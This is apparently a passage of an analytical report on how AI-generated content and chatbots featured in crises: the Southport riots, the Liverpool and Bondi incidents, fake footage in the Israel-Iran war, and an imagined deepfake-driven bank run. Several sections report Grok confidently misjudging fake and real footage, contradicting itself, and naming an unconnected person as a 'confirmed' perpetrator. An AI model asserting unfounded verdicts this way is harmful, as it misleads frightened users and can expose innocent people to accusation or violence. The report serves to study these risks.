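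On 30 July the police announced that the name circulating online was wrong, but the public still did not know who had attacked the children. The committee quotes an earlier inquiry, the Home Affairs Committee's *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025), which found that the lack of information "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow". Officials were silent mainly because the law required it, not because of elite panic. Releasing more information could have caused the murder trial to collapse, which would also have been a serious harm.

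The information vacuum explains only part of what happened. A judge allowed the press to name the suspect, Axel Rudakubana, on 1 August, but the rioting went on for several more days. Some rioters may not have heard the reports of his identity or believed them, and others had probably stopped caring whether the original story was true.

### Where the false name came from

People started the rumour about the Southport attacker. ISD's *From rumours to riots* traces it to a LinkedIn post by a man who said two of his children had been at the class and that the attacker was a "migrant". An X user shared a screenshot of the post and seems to have been the first to claim that the attacker was named "Ali Al-Shakati", had arrived by boat the year before and was on an "MI6 watch list". A careful reader might have noticed that MI5, not MI6, handles domestic terrorism, but several accounts that called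 themselves news outlets repeated the claims.

One of these was Channel3Now, a website that presented itself as a news channel. Its article placed the false name among genuine extracts from police statements. Within an hour, 270 accounts on X had mentioned the name, and X had displayed their posts nearly 3 million times. Some later reports, including The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*, describe Channel3Now as the original source of the name. In ISD's more detailed reconstruction, the X user posted it first.

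AI probably had a part in the Channel3Now article, but the evidence is indirect. One analyst inferred it from the way the article mixed police statements with the false name, as though software had harvested both. A person copying and pasting in a hurry could have produced the same mixture. Stronger evidence comes from researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They found, according to The Independent, that the site's owner had set it up through a service that offers to produce articles with AI for people who want a passive income. The owner therefore had such a tool available, but this doesn't establish that it wrote the article.

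MPs heard that Channel3Now resembled Russian operations that disguise the origin of false stories, but advertising money is a simpler explanation for why it published the article. Google told the MPs that it had stopped the site from earning money through Google ads on 31 July, two days after the article appeared. Google didn't answer their questions about how much it or Channel3Now had made.

The role of recommendation systems is better documented. X showed the false name under "Trending in the UK". TikTok suggested it as a search under "Others searched for", where people trying to find out who the attacker was could see it. Disaster researchers would expect people to look for a second source after alarming news, but here the apps showed them the same rumour again. TikTok said that it removed the suggestion the same evening and the search result the next day.

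Estimates of how far the rumour spread vary in quality. The committee cites an estimate that X displayed false or unfounded claims about the attacker 155 million times between 29 July and 9 August. Many users must have seen the claims repeatedly, so the number of people who saw them was smaller. Another estimate gives the false name a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion, about 25 times the population of the United Kingdom. That figure is close to useless as a measure of readership because it adds up the followers of every account that used the name, whether or not they saw it.

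### How a rumour gathers a crowd

Few people will attack a hotel alone, however angry they are. Most would need to expect others to join them, so what they believe other people will do matters as much as what they believe about the original attacker.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out a simple model of this in 1978. In his example, 100 people are standing in a street, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs no others, the next needs one, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first throws a brick, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if somebody who needs two others replaces the person who needs one, the first person throws the brick and nobody follows, although the two crowds are almost identical.

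Expecting others to riot can have the same effect as seeing them throw bricks. Suppose everyone in the second crowd has been reading posts about the riot and expects 20 others to take part. Then 21 people start at once, and the rest follow as the numbers grow. The expectation was unfounded at first, but it came true because people acted on it.

In the summer of 2024, social media gave people many reasons to form such beliefs. Each reader can see from a trending list or a view count that many others are looking at the same thing, which brings a rumour closer to common knowledge than a private message could. According to the committee, people then used closed groups on Telegram and WhatsApp to coordinate and incite violence. By the evening of 31 July, there had been violence outside a Holiday Inn, and police in Hampshire were dealing with disorder in Aldershot, far from Southport.

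This fits *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*, a report by the police inspectorate HMICFRS, which found no conclusive evidence that any group or network had planned the disorder. Most participants lived locally, and inspectors thought ideology had little to do with the disorder. A crowd like this can form without an organiser if enough people expect it to.

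### Whether the riots needed AI

The riots would very probably have happened without generative AI. A person invented the name, other people spread it, and ordinary recommendation systems promoted it before anyone made much use of synthetic media. Content farms also existed long before language models, and a writer at one could have put the name into an article within minutes.

Channel3Now's measurable share was small. Even if the site had caused all 3 million of those early displays, they would be about 2 per cent of the 155 million. The comparison is rough, because the larger figure covers more claims than the name alone, and an early post can influence many later ones. Still, nothing here suggests that the rumour would have died out without an automated news site.

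AI had a clearer role in the material that came afterwards. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) describes AI-generated songs urging people to "hunt down" groups they associated with the attacker, and images of white men in Union Jack T-shirts chasing caricatured Muslims. Meta left up one image in which the pursuer was a giant and another in which Muslim men chased a blonde toddler. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, later overruled it on both.

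Nobody could have mistaken these pictures for photographs of real events. They expressed anger and showed viewers that other people shared it. The committee recommended a visible label on all AI-generated content. That might help with a forged photograph of a bridge, but it would have given people who saw the giant no new information. A human cartoonist could also have drawn him, but AI let people with no skill at drawing or music produce such things while the anger was fresh.

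Granovetter's model does allow for a larger effect. If one person's reluctance can stop a riot, one song might start one, even if AI produced only a small share of the content. But under the same model, the weather that week could also have had a large effect. The model shows why a large effect from AI would be hard to rule out, but it gives no reason to think there was one.

It is harder to say whether the riots would have happened without the false story. The committee concluded that online activity, including the amplification of harmful and misleading posts by algorithms, "played a key part in driving the unrest and violence". HMICFRS was more cautious, saying that the riots had complex causes and that the speed and volume of online content fuelled their spread. The inspectorate had interviewed more than 330 people and the committee had more than 80 written submissions, but neither could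 compare the towns that rioted with similar towns that the rumour never reached, because it reached everywhere. One witness from a migrants' rights group told MPs that X had only carried the message and questioned whether the carrier should be blamed.

### Two hours in Liverpool

Ten months later, on 26 May 2025, the same police force faced a similar problem when a driver drove into the crowd at Liverpool Football Club's victory parade, injuring more than 70 people. At 19:53, according to Eastern Eye, Merseyside Police announced an arrest and described the suspect as white, British, 53 years old and local. The BBC's *Why police released details about Liverpool crash suspect so quickly* notes that this took less than two hours and attributes the speed to lessons from Southport.

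No wave of riots followed. News Sniffer's *Community leaders can help curb false claims online after attacks in UK* reports an analysis of both events that found the swift, coordinated response in Liverpool had helped keep misinformation from getting out of control.

This is encouraging, but Liverpool was an easier case in several ways. The attack in Southport killed three children. The Liverpool suspect was an adult, so the restriction on identifying a child didn't apply. Above all, the truth contradicted the rumour. If the driver had been an asylum seeker, an equally prompt statement might have brought a crowd onto the streets.

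Some people adjusted the rumour to fit the announcement. Euronews (2025) found posts claiming that the 53-year-old was a man filmed struggling with officers at the scene, and that the real driver was somebody else. The man filmed with the officers was not the suspect. Other users claimed that a man in a TikTok video of the celebrations was the driver.

Stockwell adds that 40 per cent of the speculation that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from inauthentic accounts, apparently run to earn money from engagement. These accounts were not necessarily automated, and automated accounts do not necessarily use generative AI. The figure also does not show who read or believed the posts. Removing every inauthentic account would still have left 60 per cent of the speculation in place.

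Fast disclosure has a further difficulty if the police use it selectively. Suppose, purely for illustration, that rumours about a suspect's background are true half the time. The police describe the suspect within two hours in 90 per cent of the cases where the rumour is false, but in only 20 per cent of those where it is true. If two hours pass in silence, the chance that the rumour is true is

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) = 89 per cent

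People who notice the pattern are right to treat the silence as evidence. A police force can avoid this by disclosing the same facts on the same schedule every time, but it will then sometimes confirm a rumour it would rather have denied.

### The survivor at Bondi Beach

The rumour after Southport was about who had carried out the attack. After the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, a fake image appeared to show one of the survivors faking his injuries, which supported a claim that the attack had been staged. Stockwell reports that Pravda, a pro-Kremlin disinformation network, shared the image, and that social media users saw it more than 10 million times. The image encouraged an antisemitic conspiracy theory that Israeli intelligence had orchestrated the attack.

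People could have come up with this theory without AI, as they did with similar "false flag" claims about the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013. A generated picture adds apparent evidence from the scene, which those earlier theories usually lacked. It can also do a real victim great harm even if it persuades few viewers, because he has to live among the people who believe it.

People who doubted the picture could ask Grok, X's chatbot, but The Independent reports that Grok wrongly identified it as authentic. Grok therefore reinforced the false claim, as the official alert had done for the fake wolf in Daejeon. Grok has also called a genuine Metropolitan Police video of a protest in London fake, and that false claim received two million views.

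These two cases drew attention because Grok was wrong, so they can't show how often it is right. They do show that users can't correct for its errors by trusting it more or less in general. Someone who learned from the Bondi picture to disbelieve Grok when its answer is "real" would have been no better protected when its answer was "fake". A chatbot with no reliable way to examine an image should decline to judge it. Grok's confident tone in both cases gave users no hint that its answers were guesses.

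### When software names a suspect

Errors of this kind are more dangerous when they concern who carried out an attack. After the American activist Charlie Kirk was shot in 2025, Grok identified an unconnected person as the confirmed perpetrator. Stockwell reports that this left the person "shocked". The FBI released blurry pictures of the suspect, and some users ran them through AI upscaling tools, which are meant to sharpen poor images.

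An upscaler can't recover detail that the camera never recorded. It fills the gaps with detail that is plausible given its training, so the result is a clear picture of a face that may not exist. In the Kirk case, some versions changed the suspect's facial structure and his shirt. A real person who resembles the invented face could be mistaken for the suspect. The blur in the original image made it obvious how little anyone could see, which would have given people some reason to hesitate when comparing it with a neighbour's photograph.

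People misidentify suspects without chatbots, as they did in Liverpool, but a chatbot's answer seems to come from outside the argument. A reply that calls somebody the "confirmed" attacker reads like a search result, whereas a stranger's accusation on X is obviously one person's opinion. Nobody is known to have been attacked because a chatbot named them after one of these events. After Southport, though, people attacked mosques over a name that belonged to nobody involved, and a chatbot that names a real person gives a crowd someone specific to look for.

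### Fifteen crises and what they can show

The fullest study of such events is the Alan Turing Institute's *Adding Fuel to the Fire* (February 2026), by Sam Stockwell, Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the project through a grants programme, according to Stockwell's (2025) submission to the *Meta Oversight Board*. The researchers reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts in government, industry and universities, and ran a simulated security incident (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). They identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI contributed to the spread of harmful information, including Southport, Bondi Beach and wartime cases.

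Stockwell divides the ways AI can do this into three stages. In the generation stage, somebody uses AI to make false evidence or inflammatory material. In the dissemination stage, automated news sites and bot networks spread it to large audiences. In the consumption stage, people ask a chatbot about the event, and it repeats what it finds online in an authoritative tone. The Bondi picture went through roughly all three. Separating the stages is useful because each has a different remedy. A better image detector, for example, would not stop a chatbot from repeating rumours it finds online.

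The list of 15 is less useful for judging how much AI matters. It contains only crises in which AI played some role, so it can't show how common such crises are or whether they turn out worse than others. A fair test would need a list of all major crises, whether or not AI played a role, and some measure of what people did in each. Interviews with experts and a simulation can show how harm might happen, but they don't measure whether a fake led any member of the public to go somewhere, stay away or attack someone.

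Horton reports that misleading AI content had in some instances complicated police work and encouraged real violence. The songs and images from 2024 encouraged violence in the sense that they called for it, but the Southport evidence doesn't establish that anyone committed violence because of them.

A study of British fact checks suggests that many false claims may reach people without having much effect. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 false claims that the charity Full Fact had checked and in which AI might have played a part. They judged that 46 had a substantive potential to contribute to harm, including social unrest, and that 66 had little or none. The 46 may include claims that caused no actual harm. In 24 of the 66 other cases, too few people had believed the claim for it to matter. Fact-checkers tend to choose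 claims that look important, so the harmless share of all false claims in circulation is probably larger. Only 33 of the 112 fact checks stated unequivocally that AI was involved.

### What the researchers want done

The Turing researchers mainly recommend that the British government prepare a crisis plan specifically for AI. It would set out what to monitor, how serious a threat must be before officials step in, and how AI companies should share data with them. The researchers also want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to set up channels for companies to share intelligence about threats.

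Agreeing on a threshold in advance seems worthwhile, because officials would otherwise have to argue about it during the first hours, when most of the Southport rumour's early spread occurred. The threshold would need to be based on the danger to people rather than on how much AI is involved. Officials who waited for synthetic media before acting would have started late in Southport, where the most damaging claim was a sentence someone had typed.

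For chatbots, the researchers propose a pop-up warning that answers about an unfolding incident are unreliable. This would be easy to add and better than no warning. Fadurudeen's replay of weather alerts gives some reason to doubt its effect, since an assistant instructed to disclose that it had no live alerts still described a calm day. An on-screen warning differs from an instruction to a model, but both leave the wrong answer in place. A firmer rule would stop a chatbot from naming any suspect until the police or a court had done so. It would have prevented the Kirk error, but it would also delay a few correct answers by some hours.

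The recommendation that best fits the evidence is the researchers' request that Ofcom, the communications regulator, examine the financial incentives for AI-made falsehoods in its consultation on fraudulent advertising. Profit seems to have motivated both Channel3Now and many of the fake accounts in Liverpool, and The Independent cites a count of 2,089 AI-generated "news" sites in 16 languages, many with little or no human oversight. An owner with no interest in British politics has no reason to keep such a site running if it earns nothing. However, the rules would have to work in advance, because the rioting had already started by the time Google cut off Channel3Now.

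AI could also help the police anticipate disorder. Stockwell describes SMART, a tool that uses AI to classify social media posts. Researchers used it to measure how fast the Southport rumours spread and to map where in the country they were concentrated. HMICFRS criticised forces for giving too little priority to intelligence about disorder, so such a map would clearly be useful to them. However, it would show where people were discussing a rumour, which might not be where they would riot, and the police would have to monitor a lot of lawful speech to produce it.

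The government is not known to have replied to the Turing study. It did respond to the MPs' inquiry, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its response and Ofcom's in October 2025. The committee had wanted new legislation to cover generative AI platforms, after hearing that the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful content, would have made little difference to the false claims of 2024 even if it had been fully in force. In May 2026, Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) described MPs renewing their calls for reform and the government resisting.

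## Invented footage in the Israel–Iran war of June 2025

On 13 June 2025, Israel began bombing nuclear and military sites in Iran, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones. The fighting lasted twelve days. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), the Israeli military counted 550 Iranian ballistic missiles, 36 of which struck populated areas, and 31 deaths in Israel. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) reports that the rights group HRANA had counted at least 417 dead civilians in Iran by 25 June.

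Millions of people in this war had to decide repeatedly whether to go to a shelter, stay at home or leave the city while invented footage circulated. A single attack like the one in Southport gives the public far fewer occasions to protect themselves. PolitiFact reported that Emmanuelle Saliba of the digital forensics company Get Real Labs called the war the first conflict in which her company had seen generative AI used so widely.

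### What circulated, and who made it

Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, expected many old, miscaptioned pictures on the first day. Its paper *The First AI War* reports that the organisation found none, because Tehran residents had posted so much genuine footage that there was no gap to fill.

The fakes appeared after Iran retaliated. The Tehran Times, a newspaper affiliated with the Iranian state, posted an aerial video of a city in ruins with the caption "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". The video came from a TikTok account that specialises in imaginary destruction. Iranian state television showed an AI-generated picture of a crashed Israeli F-35 jet. For weeks, officials repeated the story of downed jets, until state television retracted it on 10 July and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation". Supporters of Israel also shared AI-generated videos of pro-Israel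 protests in Tehran.

Stockwell found that most of the AI content exaggerated one country's military strength. Some of its makers wanted to raise morale at home or make their side look like the winner, and others wanted views and the money they bring. Few seem to have been trying to influence where people took shelter.

The main exception is a fake about Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) traced the fake to a network of more than 50 false accounts on X. They think an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one most likely ran the network, though they could not prove it. Israel bombed the prison on 23 June, and the accounts were posting before the bombing had finished.

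| Tehran time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:17 a.m. | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 a.m. | An account in the network reports an explosion at the prison |
| 12:05 p.m. | Another account posts an AI-made video of the prison gate blowing open |
| 12:06 p.m. | Someone posts the first genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers could find |
| 12:18 p.m. | The strikes end |
| 12:36 p.m. | The network starts calling on residents to go to the prison and free the inmates |

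The accounts also falsely assured people that the area was safe, less than half an hour after bombs had hit it. The action they called for could work only if a crowd turned up, but the network did not bring people to the prison. Fittarelli and colleagues found almost no genuine engagement with these posts, apart from one that drew 46,000 views.

Journalists were easier to fool. Several international news outlets republished the video of the gate, and Israel's foreign minister shared it too. The video showed a precise strike, but the real one killed 80 people, according to Iranian authorities.

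### How people in Israel decided to shelter

Israel's official warning system gave people little reason to consult a video. From 14 June, the Home Front Command, the army's civil defence branch, issued warnings in four stages, according to Ynetnews. People received an early warning 15 to 30 minutes before expected fire, a loud phone message when Iran launched, a siren about 90 seconds before impact and an all-clear. The siren came too late to allow much milling, but the early warning left time for it.

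INSS's *The Israeli Public and the Campaign Against Iran* (2025) reports a survey of 951 people on 15 and 16 June. As their main source of updates, 53.5 per cent named the Home Front Command's app and 16.5 per cent named social media, where they may have been following official accounts. About 89 per cent thought the official instructions were clear.

The best evidence on what people did comes from the next war, which began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iranian missiles again fell on Israel, and in late March researchers asked 1,000 people whether they went to a protected space when the sirens sounded, or to the safest available spot if they had none. According to the Myers-JDC-Brookdale Institute's *Preferences and Protective Spaces among the Israeli public during Operation "Roaring Lion"* (2026), 82 per cent said they always or usually did, as did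 93 per cent of those with a protected room in their flat or on their floor.

People who sometimes stayed put mostly cited tiredness, the hour of the night or a low chance of being hit. Many of the others could not get to the shelter in time or feared falling on the stairs. The institute does not list false information among the reasons, but it could still have played a part, because someone who stayed in bed after a post convinced them the danger was over would appear in the results as having thought the risk was low.

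People may be easier to mislead about when to leave a shelter than about when to enter one. About two-thirds of respondents followed the Home Front Command's guidance on when to come out. Some of the others left when everyone else did or after a notification on social media, and a false all-clear could mislead both groups.

Most of the fakes about Israel instead exaggerated the danger, as in a video of Tel Aviv in ruins. If such videos affect sheltering at all, they probably send more people downstairs. That can still cause distress and injuries on the stairs, but staying in bed during an attack is much more dangerous.

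### How people in Iran decided

PBS reported that Tehran had no sirens and that its tower blocks had no shelters. According to WLRN (2025), a painter in the city said state television made fun of Israelis for hiding while Iranians went up to the roof to watch.

The Israeli military posted evacuation orders for parts of Tehran on social media in Farsi, often in the middle of the night. Many residents never saw them because the Iranian government had restricted the internet, according to The World's *Iranians come together to help one another amid war* (2025). A woman called Sahar had taken her mother north to the city of Rasht to escape the bombing, but Israel struck close by on their second night there. She told Drop Site News that she had not known about the evacuation warning for the city.

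Alimardani and Gregory describe a man who stayed in the Sattar Khan district of Tehran. During the blackout, he and others relied almost entirely on state news, which played down the bombing and encouraged people to carry on as normal. When his connection returned, he wrote, "Truthfully Israel has nothing to do with us," although an Israeli strike had killed a young poet and her family in the same district days earlier. This is the clearest case of false reassurance in the war, and it came from ordinary broadcasting rather than AI-generated content.

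The largest movement of people followed a genuine post. President Trump wrote, "Everyone should immediately evacuate Tehran." The New Arab reported that a mass departure from the city of 10 million had begun by the next morning. The post was poor by Mileti and Sorensen's standard for a complete warning, because it named a place and an action but no hazard, deadline or destination. People had other reasons to leave, including the bombing, so the post cannot explain the whole exodus. Still, no fake from this war is known to have had a comparable effect.

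ChatGPT may have helped at least one person, a woman in Tehran who found that she could open it when she could not reach Google or other search engines (Michigan Public, 2025). It could not tell her whether her building was a target. But she had consulted it so often that it had the layout of her flat, and it suggested where in it to shelter. It is unknown whether the advice was good, but it did not depend on news the model lacked.

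Stockwell writes that Grok added to the uncertainty of civilians looking for safe zones by identifying fake videos of missile strikes as genuine. That is plausible, but he cites no evidence of how those civilians acted. Nobody is known to have sheltered in the wrong place, or failed to shelter, because of invented footage.

### The Haifa video and Meta's Oversight Board

On 15 June, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted a video of wrecked buildings with the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The page presented itself as a news source, but the person who posted the video was in the Philippines. Agence France-Presse had identified a nearly identical video as AI-made. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* reports that very little happened in response.

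The post received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it a total of nine times, but Meta's systems never passed it to a human reviewer. Software queued it for outside fact-checkers the same day, but they had more posts than they could handle and never reviewed it. One of the users then appealed to the Board.

Meta defended leaving the video up without a label. It said that the post did not contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm and that no outside expert had flagged it. By the time its policy staff looked at the video, they thought it was too late for a label to matter. When the Board asked who was behind the page, Meta investigated and disabled three accounts, which removed the page and the video. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money from its audience.

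In 2026 the Board overruled Meta, deciding that the video could stay up but should have carried a "High Risk AI" label, which Meta reserves for realistic AI content that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter. The Board reasoned that the video had probably distressed people but was unlikely to make Israeli civilians attack anyone or to change what their government did. Deceiving people is not in itself a sufficient reason to restrict speech, and a label restricts it less than removal does. Some members also wanted Meta to show such posts to fewer people, since the label alone does not reduce their reach.

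The Board's discussion of physical harm was about violence. It did not consider whether a frightened resident of Haifa might flee by road during an attack, the first question a disaster researcher would have asked. Given the evidence above, considering that question would probably not have changed the Board's conclusion.

The Oversight Board also explained in its decision why the label never appeared. Meta could automatically detect AI-generated content only in still images, and only if the software that made them had left a marker in the file. For video, it relied on users to declare that they had used AI, which a page posing as a news channel would not do. Meta's in-house policy team had to decide whether to apply the stronger label. The Board recommended more staff-applied labels, better detection tools and provenance records that users can see. All of these would help, but a label added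 a day after a missile attack comes too late for someone deciding whether to take shelter.

### The liar's dividend

The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron pointed out in 2018 that deepfakes, realistic AI-made recordings of people or events, can also help people dismiss real evidence against them. They called this benefit the liar's dividend. Once convincing fakes are common, someone faced with a genuine recording of something they did can say it is fake. The denial is believable because the audience knows such fakes exist and cannot easily check the recording. Chesney and Citron concluded that educating the public about deepfakes increases the dividend.

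Some invented numbers show how this works even on a sensible viewer. Suppose a woman in Tehran thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a strike has hit the next district. If it has, there is a 60 per cent chance that she will see a convincing video of it. If it has not, the chance is only 2 per cent, because few people can fake one. When she sees a video, the chance that the strike happened is

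(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 88 per cent

Suppose that cheap tools raise the 2 per cent to 30. The same video then leaves her only 33 per cent sure that the strike happened. Her reasoning is sound, and anyone who wants to deny the strike needs only to remind her how many fakes are circulating. As with forged warnings, she should still move away from the windows, but she might no longer be sure enough to leave the city.

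Factnameh saw people dismiss real evidence in this war. Many viewers thought a genuine video of an Israeli rocket hitting a busy Tehran street, with cars flying into the air, was AI-made regime propaganda. On the first day, people had also rejected a real photograph of a body in the rubble, but they said it came from Syria, a claim that doesn't depend on AI. Many of these people were presumably sincere.

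Experts could not always tell whether footage was AI-generated. Iranian state media circulated a video of a strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. Alimardani and Gregory report that some forensic specialists found signs of AI in the video, while others, including BBC Verify, found nothing conclusive. Other evidence confirmed the strike and the casualties, but an official who wanted to deny such a strike could still cite the specialists who found signs of AI.

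The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the liar's dividend as a standard feature of modern war. That is a claim about how often people try the tactic. The best experiments on whether it works come from American politics.

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults for *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, either from a written report or from a video. Some then read a statement from the politician dismissing the story as false, while others saw an apology or no response. The false denial won back some support when the evidence was written, and it did better than apologising or staying silent. It mostly failed against video evidence. The denial did not lower people's general trust in the media.

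Warnings about deepfakes can make people doubt real videos even when nobody has lied about them. In two survey experiments, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning made participants more likely to call any video fake, including real ones, and did not help them spot manipulated videos.

These results only partly apply to a bombardment. The participants were judging a politician from a safe place, many had a party to defend, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. A person under attack can hear explosions, smell smoke and call a cousin in the next street. These cues should make a false denial of a nearby strike less believable, though they help little in judging what happened in a district ten miles away. Someone who is unsure whether a missile is coming may also go to the basement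 anyway.

The finding about video may also be out of date, because the experiments took place before ordinary people could generate realistic video with matching sound, as they could by June 2025. If people trust video less now, denials may work against it about as well as they did against text. The result on warnings seems more likely to hold, because it depends on a general habit of suspicion. Officials who warn the public about AI footage during a war may also lead people to doubt real footage.

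### The case that the fears are exaggerated

In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the strongest general argument against alarm about AI-generated misinformation. People fear that generative AI will make falsehoods more numerous, better made and tailored to each reader, but they argued that none of these changes would have much effect.

There was already far more false material online than anyone could read, so adding more does little. Its effect is limited by demand, since most people see little of it and a small group with strong existing views consumes most of it. Better quality also adds little, because a real photograph with a false caption already persuades people who want to believe it, and anyone who wanted a polished fake could make one with older software. Tailored messages still have to reach their targets, and studies of political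 persuasion suggest that tailoring has modest effects. Most people get their news from established outlets. Simon and Altay returned to the subject in 2025, after a year of major elections, and found that predictions of AI-driven disruption had mostly not come true.

Much of the evidence from this war supports them. Most Israelis got their updates from the official app or other official sources. PolitiFact notes that old footage kept circulating alongside the AI videos, and it served much the same purpose. The false accounts that posted about Evin Prison had AI video, professional editing and apparent advance knowledge of the strikes, but they failed to bring crowds onto the streets.

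In 2026, AI-made war videos and satellite pictures drew hundreds of millions of views, but much of the misinformation again consisted of old clips with new captions, which take no AI to make, according to Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*. One example on Full Fact's (2026) list was a clip of a house fire in the United States, which people passed off as a missile strike on the home of the Israeli prime minister's brother.

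The argument that relying on established sources protects people is weaker for a country under a blackout. It holds when those sources are free to report, but in Tehran they were telling residents to carry on as normal. When the internet came back, people had good reason to look elsewhere, and what they found included the Evin footage. This shows that demand for unofficial material can jump within days, but not that AI material did more harm than the state broadcaster.

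### Speed, local detail and chatbots

Simon, Altay and Mercier were writing mostly about politics, where a falsehood has weeks to compete with the facts. In an emergency, the first hour matters more. According to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, journalists looking for eyewitness footage have about 30 minutes before old clips swamp the genuine ones, and that window is shrinking. At Evin, the fake was online a minute before the first genuine video that researchers could find. Whoever made it seems to have known about the strike in advance, so it is better evidence of military planning than of what an ordinary forger can do.

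The Evin fake also had local detail that old footage could not supply, because no archive contained film of the prison gate exploding. The makers appear to have started from still pictures of the gate in a 2021 article. Most propaganda doesn't need such accuracy, but a false report about a particular street, bridge or shelter does, and reports of that kind could change where people go.

Three AI-made videos of the 2025 war together drew more than 100 million views, according to a BBC count that the Oversight Board cites. Simon and his colleagues could fairly object that views don't measure belief or action. Volume probably matters more for the people who have to check content, as the unread queue in the Haifa case suggests.

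Their 2023 argument did not account for AI assistants telling people that fake footage is real. In the first days of the war, someone posted an AI-made video of a destroyed airport, supposedly Tel Aviv's, and challenged people to ask Grok whether it was real. The video got more than 6.8 million views. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) collected the 312 answers Grok gave under the post. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. It also said that text in the video named Gaza or Beirut, when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

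X lets volunteers attach a correction, called a community note, to a misleading post. Before a note appeared on this post, 31 per cent of Grok's answers wrongly confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok began citing the note about a minute after it appeared, and cited it 67 times when saying that the video was inauthentic, though some wrong answers continued. Its accuracy therefore depended a good deal on people having already checked the video, but frightened users most need an answer before that checking is finished.

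Grok did better on other claims, such as a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent. In more than 170 answers about the rumour, it consistently replied that it could not verify the story. It seems to have had more trouble judging pictures than indicating when it lacked information about a person.

Only about 7 per cent of people in a Reuters Institute survey across dozens of countries were using chatbots for news at the time, according to MPR News (2025). But people were using Grok as a second source in the first days of the war, when nearly half of its roughly 130,000 posts about the conflict concerned misinformation and verification.

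RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* describes how Grok again spread false claims about the fighting in the 2026 war, while X was paying users according to the views and shares their posts attracted. From February 2026, Full Fact routinely asked Grok, ChatGPT and several of Google's Gemini models about claims before publishing its own fact-checks of them. It found multiple errors, including pictures that models wrongly placed in Iran or Israel. Full Fact deliberately chose claims that were already causing confusion, so its tests are a fairly good guide to how chatbots perform in the first hours of an attack, though a poor one to how often they are wrong overall.

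## A bank run set off by false reports

If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, their withdrawals can make it fail, even if it was sound when the rumour began. A false report could therefore do serious damage even when there is no other danger.

In September 2025 the British think tank Demos and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security brought together 30 experts from industry, universities and government to imagine such a crisis. Demos published the results the following January as *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026).

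### How the imagined run unfolds

*Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes an attack in which a hostile state first slowly wears down confidence in British banks with exaggerated but plausible reports, troll accounts and targeted falsehoods. Then small but real thefts from bank accounts come to light. The attackers present them as evidence of a cover-up, so customers stop believing official reassurances.

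Deepfakes of trusted financial figures help fear spread through social media and messaging apps. So many people try to withdraw or transfer money that the banks' computer systems begin to fail. One bank then needs emergency support from the Treasury, which the public takes as confirmation that the banks are collapsing. By the end of the day, the whole financial system is heading toward collapse.

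Much of what frightens people in this story is true. The thefts happened, the apps are down, and there are queues at the cash machines when the BBC reports them. A fact-checker could expose the deepfakes but would still have to confirm these reports.

Seger argues that every step has some basis in real events. Scammers have already used deepfakes of the consumer finance broadcaster Martin Lewis, and one victim put £76,000 into a fund that did not exist. British banks run on old computer systems that have failed before, and only 43 per cent of Britons consider the government trustworthy.

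Precedents for the separate steps don't show how likely the whole sequence is. Suppose each of five steps has an even chance of happening once the previous one has. The chance of all five is then about 3 per cent. This isn't an estimate of the total risk, because a run could also start in other ways. But each added detail makes a scenario less likely, even as it makes it more vivid. Seger writes that such a run has not happened yet only because "the right combination of factors has not yet aligned". The same could be said of almost anything that has never happened, and the absence of such a run so far is at least weak evidence that the combination is rare.

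The experts developed three other scenarios. In one, a far-right group carries out a chemical attack, but deepfakes and coordinated falsehoods lead people to blame a minority community, which then suffers revenge attacks. In another, corrupted digital records and unverifiable evidence cause the legal system to break down. In the third, a foreign technology power uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services in Britain.

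### What an exercise like this can show

For each scenario, the participants mapped how citizens, attackers, government, platforms and service providers affect one another, then added possible interventions. They also used red-teaming, in which people think like an attacker to find weaknesses. *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, a summary of an earlier exercise by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), explains that this work is done in advance because a society's weak points are often hard to see in quiet times. A map can show, for example, that a bank's reassurances depend on the same platforms that carry the rumour.

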